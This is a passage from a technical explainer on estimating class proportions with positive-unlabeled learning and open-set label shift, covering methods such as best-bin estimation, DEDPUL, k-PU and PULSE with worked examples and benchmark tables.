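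With four cells, an analyst can check each ratio. But an X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and no two X-rays are identical, so there is no short list of regions to check. Small regions are also unreliable because some will have low ratios by chance. PU estimators differ mainly in how they handle these two problems.

### Estimators that avoid or simplify the search

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning classifiers from only positive and unlabeled data*, avoided the search by assuming that the known and new classes do not overlap. As Bekker and Davis (2018) describe the procedure in *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, the analyst pools the two samples, trains a classifier to distinguish labelled cases from unlabelled ones, and averages its predicted probabilities over held-out labelled cases. Under the no-overlap assumption, every known case should get the same probability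 $c$, which is the fraction of the pool's known cases that are labelled. When the source and target samples are equally large, $c = 1/(1+\alpha)$, so the known share $\alpha$ is $(1-c)/c$.

In the example, the assumption fails because N shares the unsure cells with A and B. The correct probability of being a source case is 0.556 in the two confident cells, 0.349 in "unsure A" and 0.484 in "unsure B". The average over source cases is 0.514, which gives a known share of 0.946 and a new share of 0.054. More data would not correct this error. The highest probability, 0.556, gives the correct new share of 0.2. Elkan and Noto considered using the highest probability but rejected it as too variable because it depends on a single case.

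Du Plessis and Sugiyama's related 2014 method scales the known distribution to match the target distribution as closely as possible. It also overestimates the known share when the classes overlap. A later version heavily penalises any share at which the scaled known distribution would exceed the target distribution somewhere. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) credits this penalty with removing the overestimate.

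In 2010, Blanchard and colleagues proposed an estimator that searches directly for the smallest ratio over increasingly complex families of regions, with a correction for sampling error in both fractions. It requires only irreducibility, but it can converge arbitrarily slowly, and the search is too large to carry out. Scott later showed that simple regions such as balls are enough, but according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the number of steps still grows as $n^d$ for $n$ cases with $d$ measurements each. For 20,000 cases with ten measurements each, that is about $10^{43}$ steps.

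Ramaswamy and colleagues test candidate values of the known share instead of searching for a region. For each candidate, their method subtracts that share of the known distribution from the target distribution and rescales the remainder. A candidate of 0.5 leaves probabilities of 0.21, 0.41, 0.17 and 0.21 in the four cells, which could describe a real class. A candidate of 0.9 leaves −0.35 in each confident cell, which is impossible for a probability.

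To apply this test to complex inputs, the method represents each distribution by its average kernel features, as distribution feature matching does. It then measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest possible distribution. With unlimited data, the distance is zero for shares up to the largest one that fits and rises for larger shares. In a finite sample the rise is gradual, so the method looks for the share at which the slope passes a threshold.

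The method assumes a smooth version of the pure-region condition, in which some function that the kernel can represent must be close to its minimum on the new class and clearly higher on the known group. If this holds exactly and the threshold is suitable, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the suitable threshold depends on the unknown share, so Ramaswamy and colleagues used rules of thumb. Their published algorithm searches only known shares up to 0.9, so it cannot report a new share below 10%. It is also slow on large samples. Ivanov (2019), in *DEDPUL*, ran it on at most 4,000 cases at a time and first reduced images to 50 dimensions.

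Bekker and Davis's method, TIcE, uses a decision tree to divide the inputs into box-shaped regions, splitting on one measurement at a time. It looks for the box with the highest proportion of labelled cases in the pool, which is also the box with the lowest ratio of target to source cases. It assumes that one of these boxes contains almost no new cases.

TIcE grows the tree on one part of the data and measures the proportions on another. Without this split, it would select boxes that contained many labelled cases by luck and then treat the luck as evidence. It also subtracts an error term from each proportion. For a box with $n$ cases and an error probability of $\delta$, this term is

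$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta n}}.$$

On large datasets, the recommended setting needs about 1,000 cases in a box to reduce the term to 0.1. Each corrected proportion is a valid lower bound on $c$, and TIcE uses the highest. Bekker and Davis acknowledge that choosing the highest invalidates the guarantee, since at least one of many bounds is more likely to be wrong than a single bound, but they argue that it works better in practice. Across 11 datasets, the average error was 0.090 at the recommended setting and 0.170 when they required 50% more cases.

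The tree is fast because its running time grows in proportion to the number of cases and measurements. Its boxes are poorly suited to images, where a single pixel carries little information about the class. Ivanov found that TIcE could do much better on such data when given a classifier's score instead of the pixels.

### Searching one score instead of all inputs

The later estimators all use this idea. They train a classifier to distinguish source cases from target cases, then look for the smallest ratio across its scores. An ideal classifier gives the same score only to inputs with the same ratio, so grouping inputs by score preserves the ratios. In the example, the two confident cells have the same ratio and merge into one bin that contains 70% of the source data and 56% of the target data.

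The scores need not be correct probabilities. Ivanov notes that a classifier could give scores too close to 0.5 and still preserve the smallest ratio, as long as inputs with the same score have the same ratio. Elkan and Noto's method would give a wrong answer with such scores because it uses the actual score values.

AlphaMax, Jain and colleagues' method, estimates the distribution of scores in each sample. It calculates how likely the data are under the best-fitting mixture for each candidate value of the known share. The likelihood should be flat up to the largest share that fits, which is 0.8 in the example, and then fall. AlphaMax returns the share at which the likelihood starts to fall.

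The method relies on irreducibility and on good estimates of the two score distributions. The bend is harder to locate in a finite sample, and the estimate has not been proved to converge to the true share. The method can also be slow. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) reports about 10 minutes for 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases, and 12 hours for 8,903 labelled and 49,097 unlabelled cases.

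DEDPUL, Ivanov's method, also estimates the two score distributions, but it uses the whole target sample to find the share. Ivanov was concerned that the smallest ratio depends on one noisy point and is therefore often too low. DEDPUL starts with the share of known classes set to 1 and repeats two steps. It calculates the probability that each target case belongs to a known class, as the current share times the source density divided by the target density, capped at 1. It then sets the share to the average of these probabilities.

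In the example, the first pass gives a probability of 1.25 in the confident cells. The method reduces this to 1, and the average probability is then 0.86. The next two passes give averages of 0.818 and 0.805, and the share converges to 0.8. At that point no probability exceeds 1, so the average equals the current share and the process stops.

Errors in the estimated densities can prevent this. Sometimes the share falls to zero, which would mean that every target case is new. DEDPUL then tries a grid of candidate shares instead and chooses the one where the gap between the candidate and the average probability starts to widen most sharply. Ivanov could not explain why the failure happens in some datasets but not others.

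DEDPUL beat the kernel method and TIcE overall on artificial data and on ten standard datasets, with known shares from 0.05 to 0.95. When Ivanov replaced the averaging step with a low percentile of the ratio, the errors became much larger. The method also depended on two rules for smoothing the ratio, both without theoretical guarantees.

### Best-bin estimation

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, returned to the smallest ratio and added an explicit penalty for small regions. Their method, best-bin estimation, has five steps:

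1. Divide the source cases and the target cases each into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a classifier on the training parts to distinguish source cases from target cases.
3. Score the held-out cases, with higher scores for those that look more like source cases.
4. For each threshold $c$, calculate $\hat S(c)$ and $\hat T(c)$, the fractions of held-out source and target cases that score at least $c$. These cases form the "top bin" for that threshold.
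5. Choose the threshold that minimises the sum of the ratio and a penalty, and report the ratio there as the known share.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{\hat T(c)}{\hat S(c)} + \frac{1+\gamma}{\hat S(c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_t}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_s}}\right),$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of held-out source and target cases. The square roots limit how far the two sample fractions are likely to be from the true ones at any threshold, with an error probability of $\delta$. Dividing by $\hat S(c)$ makes the penalty large for small bins, where a few cases can change the ratio a lot.

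The extra margin $\gamma$ stops the method from choosing an extremely small bin and is needed for the proof. Garg and colleagues set it to 0.01 and saw no significant difference when they set it to zero. One line of the published algorithm swaps the names of the source and target fractions, which the formula above corrects.

Suppose each side has 10,000 held-out cases, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0$. Each square root is 0.0136, so the penalty is 0.0272 divided by the fraction of source cases in the bin.

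| Top bin | Source cases | Target cases | Ratio | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high scores only | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 13.58 | 14.13 |
| High scores | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.136 | 0.886 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 1.027 |

The middle bin has the lowest sum, so the estimated known share is 0.75 and the new share is 0.25. Choosing the smallest ratio without a penalty would have given a new share of 0.45, based on 31 cases. The standard error of that ratio is about 0.21, compared with about 0.02 for the middle bin, so the ratio is compatible with a true value of 0.75.

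We can also conclude from the sum, with 90% confidence, that the known share is at most 0.886, so at least 11% of the target cases are new. This limit requires independent samples and a known group that has not changed, but it doesn't require a pure region.

The penalty helps choose the bin but is not part of the estimate. This is one difference from Scott's earlier heuristic, which corrects both fractions for sampling error and reports the corrected ratio. Adding the penalty to the estimate in the example would similarly raise it from 0.75 to 0.886 and cut the new share by more than half. On four image tasks, Garg and colleagues measured errors of 0.037 to 0.158 for Scott's heuristic and 0.008 to 0.120 for best-bin estimation.

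### The size and purity of the bin

Best-bin estimation assumes that some top bin contains a reasonable fraction of the known cases and no new ones. Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate then converges to the true known share, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when both samples have size $n$. If the best bin contains some new cases, the estimate stays too high by $(1-\alpha)N(R)/S(R)$, the same term as in the ratio argument.

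The classifier can rank some cases wrongly as long as its highest scores go only to known points. Garg and colleagues give an example with two triangular groups of points that a horizontal line would separate. A linear classifier trained on known and unlabelled points learns a tilted line instead, so it ranks some points wrongly, but its highest scores still go only to known points.

A pure bin can be too small to use, especially when the new class is rare. If a pure bin contains a fraction $S$ of the source cases, its expected sum is $\alpha + 0.0272/S$ in the setting above. The bin with all cases has a sum of 1.0272 and gives a new share of zero. The pure bin beats it only if

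$$S > \frac{0.0272}{\pi_{k+1}+0.0272}.$$

The pure bin must contain at least 12% of the source cases if the new share is 20%, and at least 35% if the new share is 5%. With 100,000 held-out cases on each side, the 35% requirement falls to 15%. If no pure bin is large enough, the method uses a bin containing some new cases and underestimates the new share. An early outbreak is therefore much harder to measure than a large one, even if some known cases are easy to recognise.

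### The 2021 experiments

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and film reviews (IMDb). They divided each dataset into a known and a new group and set the known share to 0.5. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimates of that share.

| Known and new groups | Elkan and Noto | Kernel method | AlphaMax | TIcE | DEDPUL | Best bin | Best bin with retraining |
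|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two halves of the categories | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs and cats | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.170 | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.078 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| IMDb, positive and negative reviews | 0.120 | not tested | 0.070 | not tested | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

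Best-bin estimation and DEDPUL performed about equally well when they used the same classifier. The kernel method matched them on digits but did much worse on photographs. The figure for TIcE in the first row is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 0.194 for the same test.

The results for Elkan and Noto, AlphaMax, DEDPUL and best-bin estimation without retraining are better than a real user could expect. Garg and colleagues stopped training where the classifier was most accurate, which they found using true labels that a user wouldn't have. The stopping point matters because a large neural network eventually memorises which training cases were unlabelled. It then gives low scores to all of them, including those from known classes, and the top bin becomes less pure. With a practical stopping rule that needs no true labels, classification accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task fell from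 78.3% to 60.4%.

The version with retraining does not need the true labels. After an initial period of ordinary training, it estimates the known share and temporarily removes that fraction of the unlabelled training cases, starting with those most similar to known cases. It then trains the classifier on the rest, and repeats the process after every pass through the data. Removing likely known cases stops the network from learning to classify them as unlabelled, which improves the classifier and the next estimate. The initial period is usually necessary because early estimates of the known share are often close to 1, which would remove nearly all the unlabelled cases.

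Retraining could not make up for a poor classifier. With a simple network unsuited to photographs, retraining had an error of 0.225 on the first CIFAR-10 task, compared with 0.177 for best-bin estimation alone and 0.138 for DEDPUL. Retraining gave the lowest error on four of five small tabular datasets, with errors from 0.001 to 0.071. DEDPUL did better on the fifth, which contained satellite measurements.

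One test made the groups overlap. The known group contained the digits 0 to 7 and the new group the digits 3 to 9, so five digits belonged to both. The error was 0.035 with retraining and 0.100 without it. The digits 0, 1 and 2 occurred only in the known group, so a pure region still existed.

In all these results, half of the target data belonged to the new class. Garg and colleagues also varied this share, but for CIFAR-10 and IMDb they left out high shares of known classes because every method gave trivial estimates there. The share of known classes is also high at the start of an outbreak, when most patients still have known diseases.

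### Estimators since 2021

These experiments used older networks trained only on a few thousand small photographs. A current pretrained model would separate dogs from cats much better, so errors on the same images would probably be lower today. Better classifiers can enlarge the pure bin, but they can't create one if the new class resembles every kind of known case.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the best-bin method to estimate the proportion of positive cases when training a model that writes X-ray reports. The paper's summary of the method mentions choosing the smallest ratio but omits the penalty, so code based on that summary alone would choose the bin with 20 source cases in the earlier example.

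Other recent work changes the pure-region assumption rather than the search. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) points out that best-bin estimation does not build this assumption into its algorithm. The assumption only justifies the result afterwards, so the method returns a share whether or not a pure region exists. The paper instead models how the ratio of the new density to the known density depends on the inputs.

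Liu and colleagues use a simpler form of this model, in which the logarithm of the density ratio is a linear function of chosen features. For example, suppose both classes have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for the known class and 1 for the new class. The ratio of the new density to the known one is then $e^{x-0.5}$. The two classes overlap everywhere, so there is no pure region, but only one share fits the formula. The method also provides confidence intervals for the shares. However, the chosen features may not describe the true ratio.

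*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) combines unlabelled samples with different proportions, as Kanamori and colleagues do, but for only two samples and two groups. If known cases make up 80% of patients at one hospital and 50% at another, then five thirds of the first hospital's distribution minus two thirds of the second's equals the distribution of known cases. The analyst has to estimate the two percentages, but does not need labelled cases from either group. The method suits a new disease that has spread unevenly, provided that each group looks the same at both hospitals.

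### Why a shift among the known classes breaks the method

The ratio argument compares the target data with one fixed known distribution. If the balance of known classes changes, that distribution no longer describes the known cases in the target data. The balance does change in the original worked example, where the target shares are 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for N.

| Score cell | Source data | Target data | Target divided by source |
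|---|---|---|---|
| Confident A | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Unsure A | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| Unsure B | 0.15 | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| Confident B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The smallest ratio is now 0.60, so the estimated new share is 0.40, twice the true value. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, the analyst would report 400 cases of the new disease when there are 200. The ratio of 0.60 comes from A alone, whose share has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. When every known class has a pure region, the method finds the class that has declined most and returns

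$$\min_j \frac{\pi_j}{s_j},$$

the target share of that class divided by its source share. It treats the decline as if it applied to the whole known group.

The error can be large even if there is no new class. Suppose a clinic collects its source data in winter, when 10% of patients have influenza, and its target data in summer, when 2% do. The ratio for influenza is 0.2, so the analyst would conclude that 80% of the summer patients have a new disease. The penalty in best-bin estimation would not prevent this. If 70% of influenza cases fall in a pure region, that region contains 7% of the source data, and its ratio plus penalty is $0.2 + 0.0272/0.07 = 0.59$, far below the 1.03 for all patients.

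The estimated new share is therefore no longer a lower bound, as it was when only irreducibility failed. A larger sample does not correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong ratio more precise.

Some regions would still give the right answer. "Confident A" and "confident B" together contain 70% of each known class and none of N. They hold 56% of the target data and 70% of the source data, so the ratio is the correct 0.80. However, the estimator searches for the smallest ratio, and the classifier's ranking directs it towards A. A is rarer in the target data, so a classifier trained to distinguish the two samples ranks confident A cases highest.

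We can't tell which explanation is right from the two samples alone. Ivanov describes the same ambiguity in PU learning when some known cases are more likely than others to be labelled. If a type of case is common in the labelled sample but rare in the unlabelled one, the known share may be low, or the labelled sample may contain too many cases of that type.

The 2022 paper on open-set label shift by Garg and colleagues avoids the problem by resampling the source data so that the known classes have the same relative proportions as in the target data. In the example, the resampled source would contain A and B in the ratio three to five, and target mass divided by source mass would be 0.80 in both confident cells. But the analyst does not know the three-to-five ratio and has to estimate it from target data that contain the new class.

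## Estimating every class share when the known classes also shift

One way to find the balance of the known classes is to estimate the share of each one separately, as Sanderson and Scott do.

### One problem for each known class

To estimate the share of class $j$, the analyst treats its labelled cases as the positives and everything else in the target data, including the other known classes, as an unknown remainder:

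$$p_t(x) = \pi_j f_j(x) + (1-\pi_j)\,h_j(x).$$

Here $h_j$ is the distribution of all target cases outside class $j$. Estimating the share of class $j$ is an ordinary PU problem, and a shift among the known classes doesn't affect it because label shift leaves $f_j$ unchanged. Solving this problem for each of the $k$ known classes gives their shares, and the new class's share is 1 minus their sum. In the worked example, the pure regions "confident A" and "confident B" gave shares of 0.30 and 0.50, which left 0.20 for N.

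Sanderson and Scott proved that these estimates converge to the true shares under their extension of irreducibility to several classes. They found Blanchard and colleagues' estimator too conservative in practice, so they replaced it with the slope of a curve. For each known class, they train a classifier to separate that class's cases from target cases. They then lower the threshold for calling a case "target" and plot the fraction of target cases above it against the fraction of the known class's cases above it. The last cases to pass the threshold look most like the known class, so the slope at the end of the curve is the smallest ratio of target cases to known cases.

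For A in the example, the three cells other than "confident A" contain 79% of the target data and 30% of A's cases. Adding "confident A" raises both to 100%, so the final slope is $0.21/0.70 = 0.30$. With real data the end of the curve is noisy, so Sanderson and Scott fit a smooth curve and use its slope.

Sanderson and Scott tested the method on 13 datasets with two classes and five with three to seven classes. They withheld one class from training and varied its share of the test data from 1% to 99%. The competing methods could not estimate a new class's share, so Sanderson and Scott set those estimates to zero. The competing methods' errors rose linearly with the true share, while the new method adapted to changes in that share.

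Allowing for a new class makes the estimates less accurate when there isn't one. When every class was present in the source data, the total error over the known classes averaged 0.143 on the five larger problems, compared with 0.098 for EM. On Segment, a seven-class dataset, the error was 0.183, compared with 0.027 for EM.

### How small errors add up

Garg and colleagues call this reduction *k*-PU in their 2022 paper on open-set label shift. They point out that PU estimators tend to overestimate the known class's share. The error may be small for one class, but the errors from all $k$ classes accumulate in the estimate of the new class's share.

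Suppose the region used for class $j$ contains a fraction $S_j$ of that class's cases and a fraction $O_j$ of all other target cases. With unlimited data, the estimated share of class $j$ is

$$\pi_j + (1-\pi_j)\frac{O_j}{S_j},$$

so the new class's estimate falls below its true share by the sum of the second terms. Random errors in the $k$ estimates partly cancel when added. These errors can't cancel, because none of them is negative.

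For example, suppose each region contains 50% of its own class and only 0.2% of the other cases. With A and B as the only known classes, the error in the new share is only $0.004 \times (0.7+0.5) = 0.005$. With 85 known classes and a true new share of 0.298, the same impurity adds 0.337 to the sum of the estimated known shares. That sum then exceeds one, so the analyst has to report a new share of zero.

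Small samples make such impurity more likely. Best-bin estimation, which chooses a high-scoring region by minimising a ratio plus a penalty for small bins, has to use a separate source sample for each class. Suppose a class has 50 held-out source cases and there are 5,000 held-out target cases. With the earlier settings, the penalty is 0.211 divided by the fraction of the class in the bin. Enlarging the bin from 60% to 90% of the class reduces the penalty by 0.117, so the method would choose the larger bin even if contamination raised the estimated share by 0.11. That error is much larger than the average share of a known class, which is 0.008 if 85 known classes make up 70% of the target data.

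### PULSE

Garg and colleagues' alternative, PULSE, uses the separate estimates only to find the balance among the known classes. It then estimates the new share by solving one PU problem. The name stands for "positive and unlabeled learning post label shift estimation". The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the source and target data each into a training part and a held-out part, and train an ordinary classifier for the $k$ known classes on the source training part.
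2. For each known class, apply best-bin estimation to the classifier's score for that class, comparing held-out source cases of the class with all held-out target cases. This gives a rough share $r_j$.
3. Divide each rough share by the total of all the rough shares. The results, $\hat\rho_j$, are the estimated relative shares of the known classes.
4. Resample the source data so that the known classes have these relative shares.
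5. Train a second classifier to distinguish the resampled source data from the target data, and use best-bin estimation on its scores to find the combined known share, $\hat\alpha$. The training alternates with the estimation, as in the retraining version of best-bin estimation.
6. Report $1-\hat\alpha$ as the new class's share and $\hat\alpha\hat\rho_j$ as the share of each known class.

In the worked example, the rough shares are 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B. Dividing each by their total of 0.80 gives relative shares of 0.375 and 0.625. The next table compares the resampled source data with the target data.

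| Score cell | Resampled source data | Target data | Target divided by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident A | 0.2625 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Unsure A | 0.1375 | 0.27 | 1.96 |
| Unsure B | 0.1625 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| Confident B | 0.4375 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The smallest ratio is 0.80, so the new class's share is 0.20. Before resampling, the smallest ratio was 0.60, which gave the new class a share of 0.40. The final shares of A and B are $0.80 \times 0.375 = 0.30$ and $0.80 \times 0.625 = 0.50$.

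### What the second stage corrects

The rough shares in this example were already correct, so *k*-PU gives the same answer. The two methods differ when the rough shares are wrong. If both are 20% too high, at 0.36 and 0.60, *k*-PU subtracts them from one and leaves only 0.04 for N. The ratio of the two shares is still three to five, so PULSE returns the correct 0.20.

Errors that are not proportional to the shares cancel only partly. If both rough shares are too high by 0.05, *k*-PU gives a new share of 0.10. The relative shares become 0.389 and 0.611, which puts too many cases of A in the resampled source data. The ratio for "confident A" falls to 0.771, and PULSE returns a new share of 0.229. Its error is 0.029, compared with 0.10 for *k*-PU.

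The second stage also checks whether the rough shares fit the target data together. In the earlier three-cell example of separability, A and B share two cells and only the new class appears in the third. The rough shares are 0.55 for A and 0.67 for B, which total more than one, so *k*-PU leaves no share for the new class.

PULSE rescales these shares to 0.450 and 0.550. The resampled source data then fill the two shared cells in proportions 0.435 and 0.565, while the target proportions are 0.33 and 0.47, so the target-to-source ratios are 0.76 and 0.83. Subtracting the smaller ratio from 1 gives a share of 0.24 for the new class, close to the true 0.20. The final estimates for the known classes are less accurate, at 0.34 for A and 0.42 for B, against true values of 0.30 and 0.50.

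PULSE overestimated the new share in both cases, which is the usual effect of errors in the relative shares. If every known class has a pure region, the smallest ratio equals the true known share multiplied by the smallest value of $\rho_j/\hat\rho_j$, where $\rho_j$ is the true relative share. That value can't exceed one, because both sets of relative shares add up to one. Impure bins in the second stage have the opposite effect, so a PULSE estimate can be too high or too low even with unlimited data. The *k*-PU estimate can't be too high with unlimited data, so it remains a valid lower bound under label shift, although it is often zero.

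An error in the relative share of a very rare known class does less harm. If a class makes up 1% of the resampled source data, a bin containing only that class holds at most 1% of the data. With 10,000 held-out cases on each side, the penalty for a bin that small is at least 2.7, so best-bin estimation would not choose it.

### Error bounds

Garg and colleagues bound the error of the rough shares. With $n$ source cases and $m$ target cases, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

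$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}|r_j-\pi_j| \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-\pi_j)\frac{O_j}{S_j} + C\,k\sqrt{\log(4k/\delta)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

The first sum is the contamination from the previous example. If every class has a pure top bin, this sum is zero and the estimates converge to the true shares. The constant $C$ depends on how large those bins are.

The sampling error grows quickly with $k$ because the known classes share the source data. Each class has roughly $n/k$ source cases, so its sampling error is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, and $k$ such errors add up to $k\sqrt{k/n}$. Keeping the same bound while going from 10 known classes to 100 would require about 1,000 times as much source data and 100 times as much target data, ignoring the logarithm.

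The new share has its own bound. Let $R$ be the best bin for the second classifier. Let $\hat S(R)$ be the fraction of the resampled source data in that bin, $S(R)$ the fraction that would be there with the correct relative shares, and $N(R)$ the fraction of the new class there. The error in the new share is at most

$$(1-\pi_{k+1})\frac{|S(R)-\hat S(R)|}{\hat S(R)} + \pi_{k+1}\frac{N(R)}{\hat S(R)} + C'\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

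When the rough shares were 0.35 and 0.55, the first term was $0.8 \times (0.2722-0.2625)/0.2722 = 0.029$, which was the whole error. The number of known classes affects this bound only through the accuracy of the resampling inside the chosen bin, where errors in relative shares can cancel. The bound still depends on a pure bin, and Garg and colleagues list the lack of one as a way PULSE can fail.

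### Experiments on seven datasets

Garg and colleagues built seven tests from existing labelled datasets. They randomly chose which classes would form the new class, then split the cases of each remaining class between source and target in random proportions, so the balance of known classes shifted. This design guarantees label shift, because both parts of each known class come from the same collection.

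The CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Entity30 datasets contain photographs, and Newsgroups contains text on 20 topics. Tabula Muris contains measurements of mouse cells, BreakHis contains microscope images of breast tumours, and DermNet contains photographs of skin diseases. Garg and colleagues trained the networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Entity30 from scratch, because the usual pretraining images include some of the withheld classes. They used no target labels to tune PULSE or decide when to stop training.

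The next table gives the average absolute error in the estimated share of the new class over three runs. The plain discriminator learns to separate source from target data, uses Elkan and Noto's estimator, and assumes that the balance of known classes has not changed. BODA is a neural network method for open-set domain adaptation, a broader problem in which the known classes may also change in appearance. BODA doesn't estimate shares, so Garg and colleagues used the fraction of target cases that it labelled as new.

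| Dataset | Known classes | True new share | BODA | Plain discriminator | *k*-PU | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.215 | 0.162 | 0.331 | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85 | 0.298 | 0.410 | 0.046 | 0.298 | 0.078 |
| Entity30 | 24 | 0.394 | 0.189 | 0.135 | 0.394 | 0.054 |
| Newsgroups | 16 | 0.373 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.373 | 0.061 |
| Tabula Muris | 28 | 0.637 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.307 | 0.058 |
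| BreakHis | 6 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| DermNet | 18 | 0.313 | 0.207 | 0.083 | 0.313 | 0.043 |

PULSE had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets. On CIFAR-100, Entity30, Newsgroups and DermNet, *k*-PU estimated the new class's share at about zero, so its error equals the true share. It did well only on CIFAR-10 and BreakHis, which have the fewest known classes. This fits the explanation that errors accumulate. On CIFAR-100, the *k*-PU errors for the known classes added up to 6.31, so the estimated shares of those classes must have totalled at least 5.6, when the true total was 0.70.

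PULSE's advantage is less consistent for the known shares. On CIFAR-10, its total error over those shares was 0.091, compared with 0.062 for *k*-PU. On Tabula Muris, it was 0.388, compared with 0.279 for *k*-PU and 0.200 for BODA. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.365, far below *k*-PU's but still about half of the known classes' combined share. A method can therefore estimate the new class's share well and still estimate the known shares poorly.

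The plain discriminator beat PULSE on CIFAR-100, possibly because its two errors offset each other. Ignoring a shift among the known classes makes the estimated share of the new class too high, while Elkan and Noto's estimator makes it too low when classes overlap. Further tests are consistent with this explanation. When Garg and colleagues raised the new class's true share on CIFAR-100 from 0.298 to 0.448 and then 0.568, the discriminator's error grew from 0.046 to 0.092 and 0.187. PULSE's errors were 0.078, 0.052 and 0.088.

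They varied the new share on CIFAR-10 and Newsgroups as well, and PULSE had the lowest error in six of the nine settings. BODA did best on CIFAR-100 at the highest new share, with an error of 0.030. The discriminator did best on Newsgroups when 77% of the target data were new, with an error of 0.064, compared with 0.179 for PULSE.

The result also depends on the PU methods inside PULSE. Garg and colleagues replaced best-bin estimation with DEDPUL and the training objective with an older one. The error rose from 0.008 to 0.050 on CIFAR-10, from 0.078 to 0.231 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.061 to 0.223 on Newsgroups. They changed both parts together, so the test does not show which change raised the error more.

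Better features, obtained by pretraining the networks without labels, reduced the PULSE error from 0.078 to 0.052 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.054 to 0.002 on Entity30. The discriminator still did slightly better on CIFAR-100, with an error of 0.041. Pretraining hardly changed the *k*-PU error there, which was 0.297.

In all seven main tests, the new class's share was above 20%. A smaller experiment used photographs of faces, with seven known age groups and a new group of people over 70. Ignoring the new group gave an error of 0.11, implying a true share of about 0.11. The error was also 0.11 for *k*-PU, 0.08 for the discriminator, and 0.01 for PULSE. PULSE's result is encouraging because neighbouring age groups look alike. However, it comes from a single dataset, and 11% is still large compared with a new class's share at the start of an outbreak.

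### Why the domain adaptation methods did badly

Garg and colleagues tested five open-set domain adaptation methods in detail on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate, DANCE, labelled 70.4% of target images correctly, and the least accurate, UAN, 15.4%. PULSE reached 86.1%, and it had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points over the next-best method. But when the new class's share on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.583, *k*-PU was more accurate than PULSE, at 89.9% against 83.7%.

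Garg and colleagues suggest that the results are poor partly because several of the methods label a case as new when the network's uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. A threshold that works for one dataset and share of new cases may not work for another. PULSE estimates the share first and uses it to guide the classification.

The methods also train the network to make the known classes look the same in source and target data. This is useful when a new camera changes every image, but under label shift each known class already looks the same in both. Matching can also do harm if the class balance has changed. For example, if A makes up half the source data and 30% of the target data, the network can improve the match by making some cases of B or N look like A.

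Garg and colleagues tested both explanations on CIFAR-10. Removing the matching objectives raised the accuracy of DANCE from 70.4% to 72.5% and of UAN from 15.4% to 19.6%. Choosing the best possible threshold raised accuracy further, to 75.6% and 33.1%. Both methods remained well behind PULSE, so the two explanations account for only part of the gap. The comparison also favors PULSE, because the tests satisfy its assumptions exactly and don't include the changes in appearance that the other methods are designed to handle.

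### A density ratio model

PULSE needs regions where the new class is absent or very rare. The density ratio model of Liu and colleagues does without them. With class 1 as the baseline, it is

$$f_j(x) = f_1(x)\,\exp\!\big(a_j + b_j^{\top}\phi(x)\big), \qquad j = 2,\dots,k+1.$$

The vector $\phi(x)$ contains features the analyst chooses, such as the measurements and their squares. Both $a_j$ and $b_j$ are unknown, and the model assumes no particular form for the baseline distribution $f_1$. For example, the model holds with the measurements alone as features if all the classes are normal distributions with the same variances and correlations.

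The earlier example of two overlapping normal classes, where the ratio of the new density to the known one is $e^{x-0.5}$, shows why this restriction can determine the shares. An analyst who wrongly counts some known cases as new might get a class with the ratio $0.5 + 0.5e^{x-0.5}$. As $x$ decreases, this ratio levels off at 0.5, while the exponential of a linear function would keep falling towards zero. The wrong answer therefore violates the model, even though it fits the target data perfectly.

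Liu and colleagues prove that the shares and distributions are identifiable if the new class's share is above zero, the classes have different coefficients and no feature duplicates the others. The features must also restrict which distributions the model can describe. With a separate indicator for each of four score cells, the model could describe any set of distributions that give all four cells positive probability, and many different shares would again fit the data.

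### Fitting the model by repeated regression

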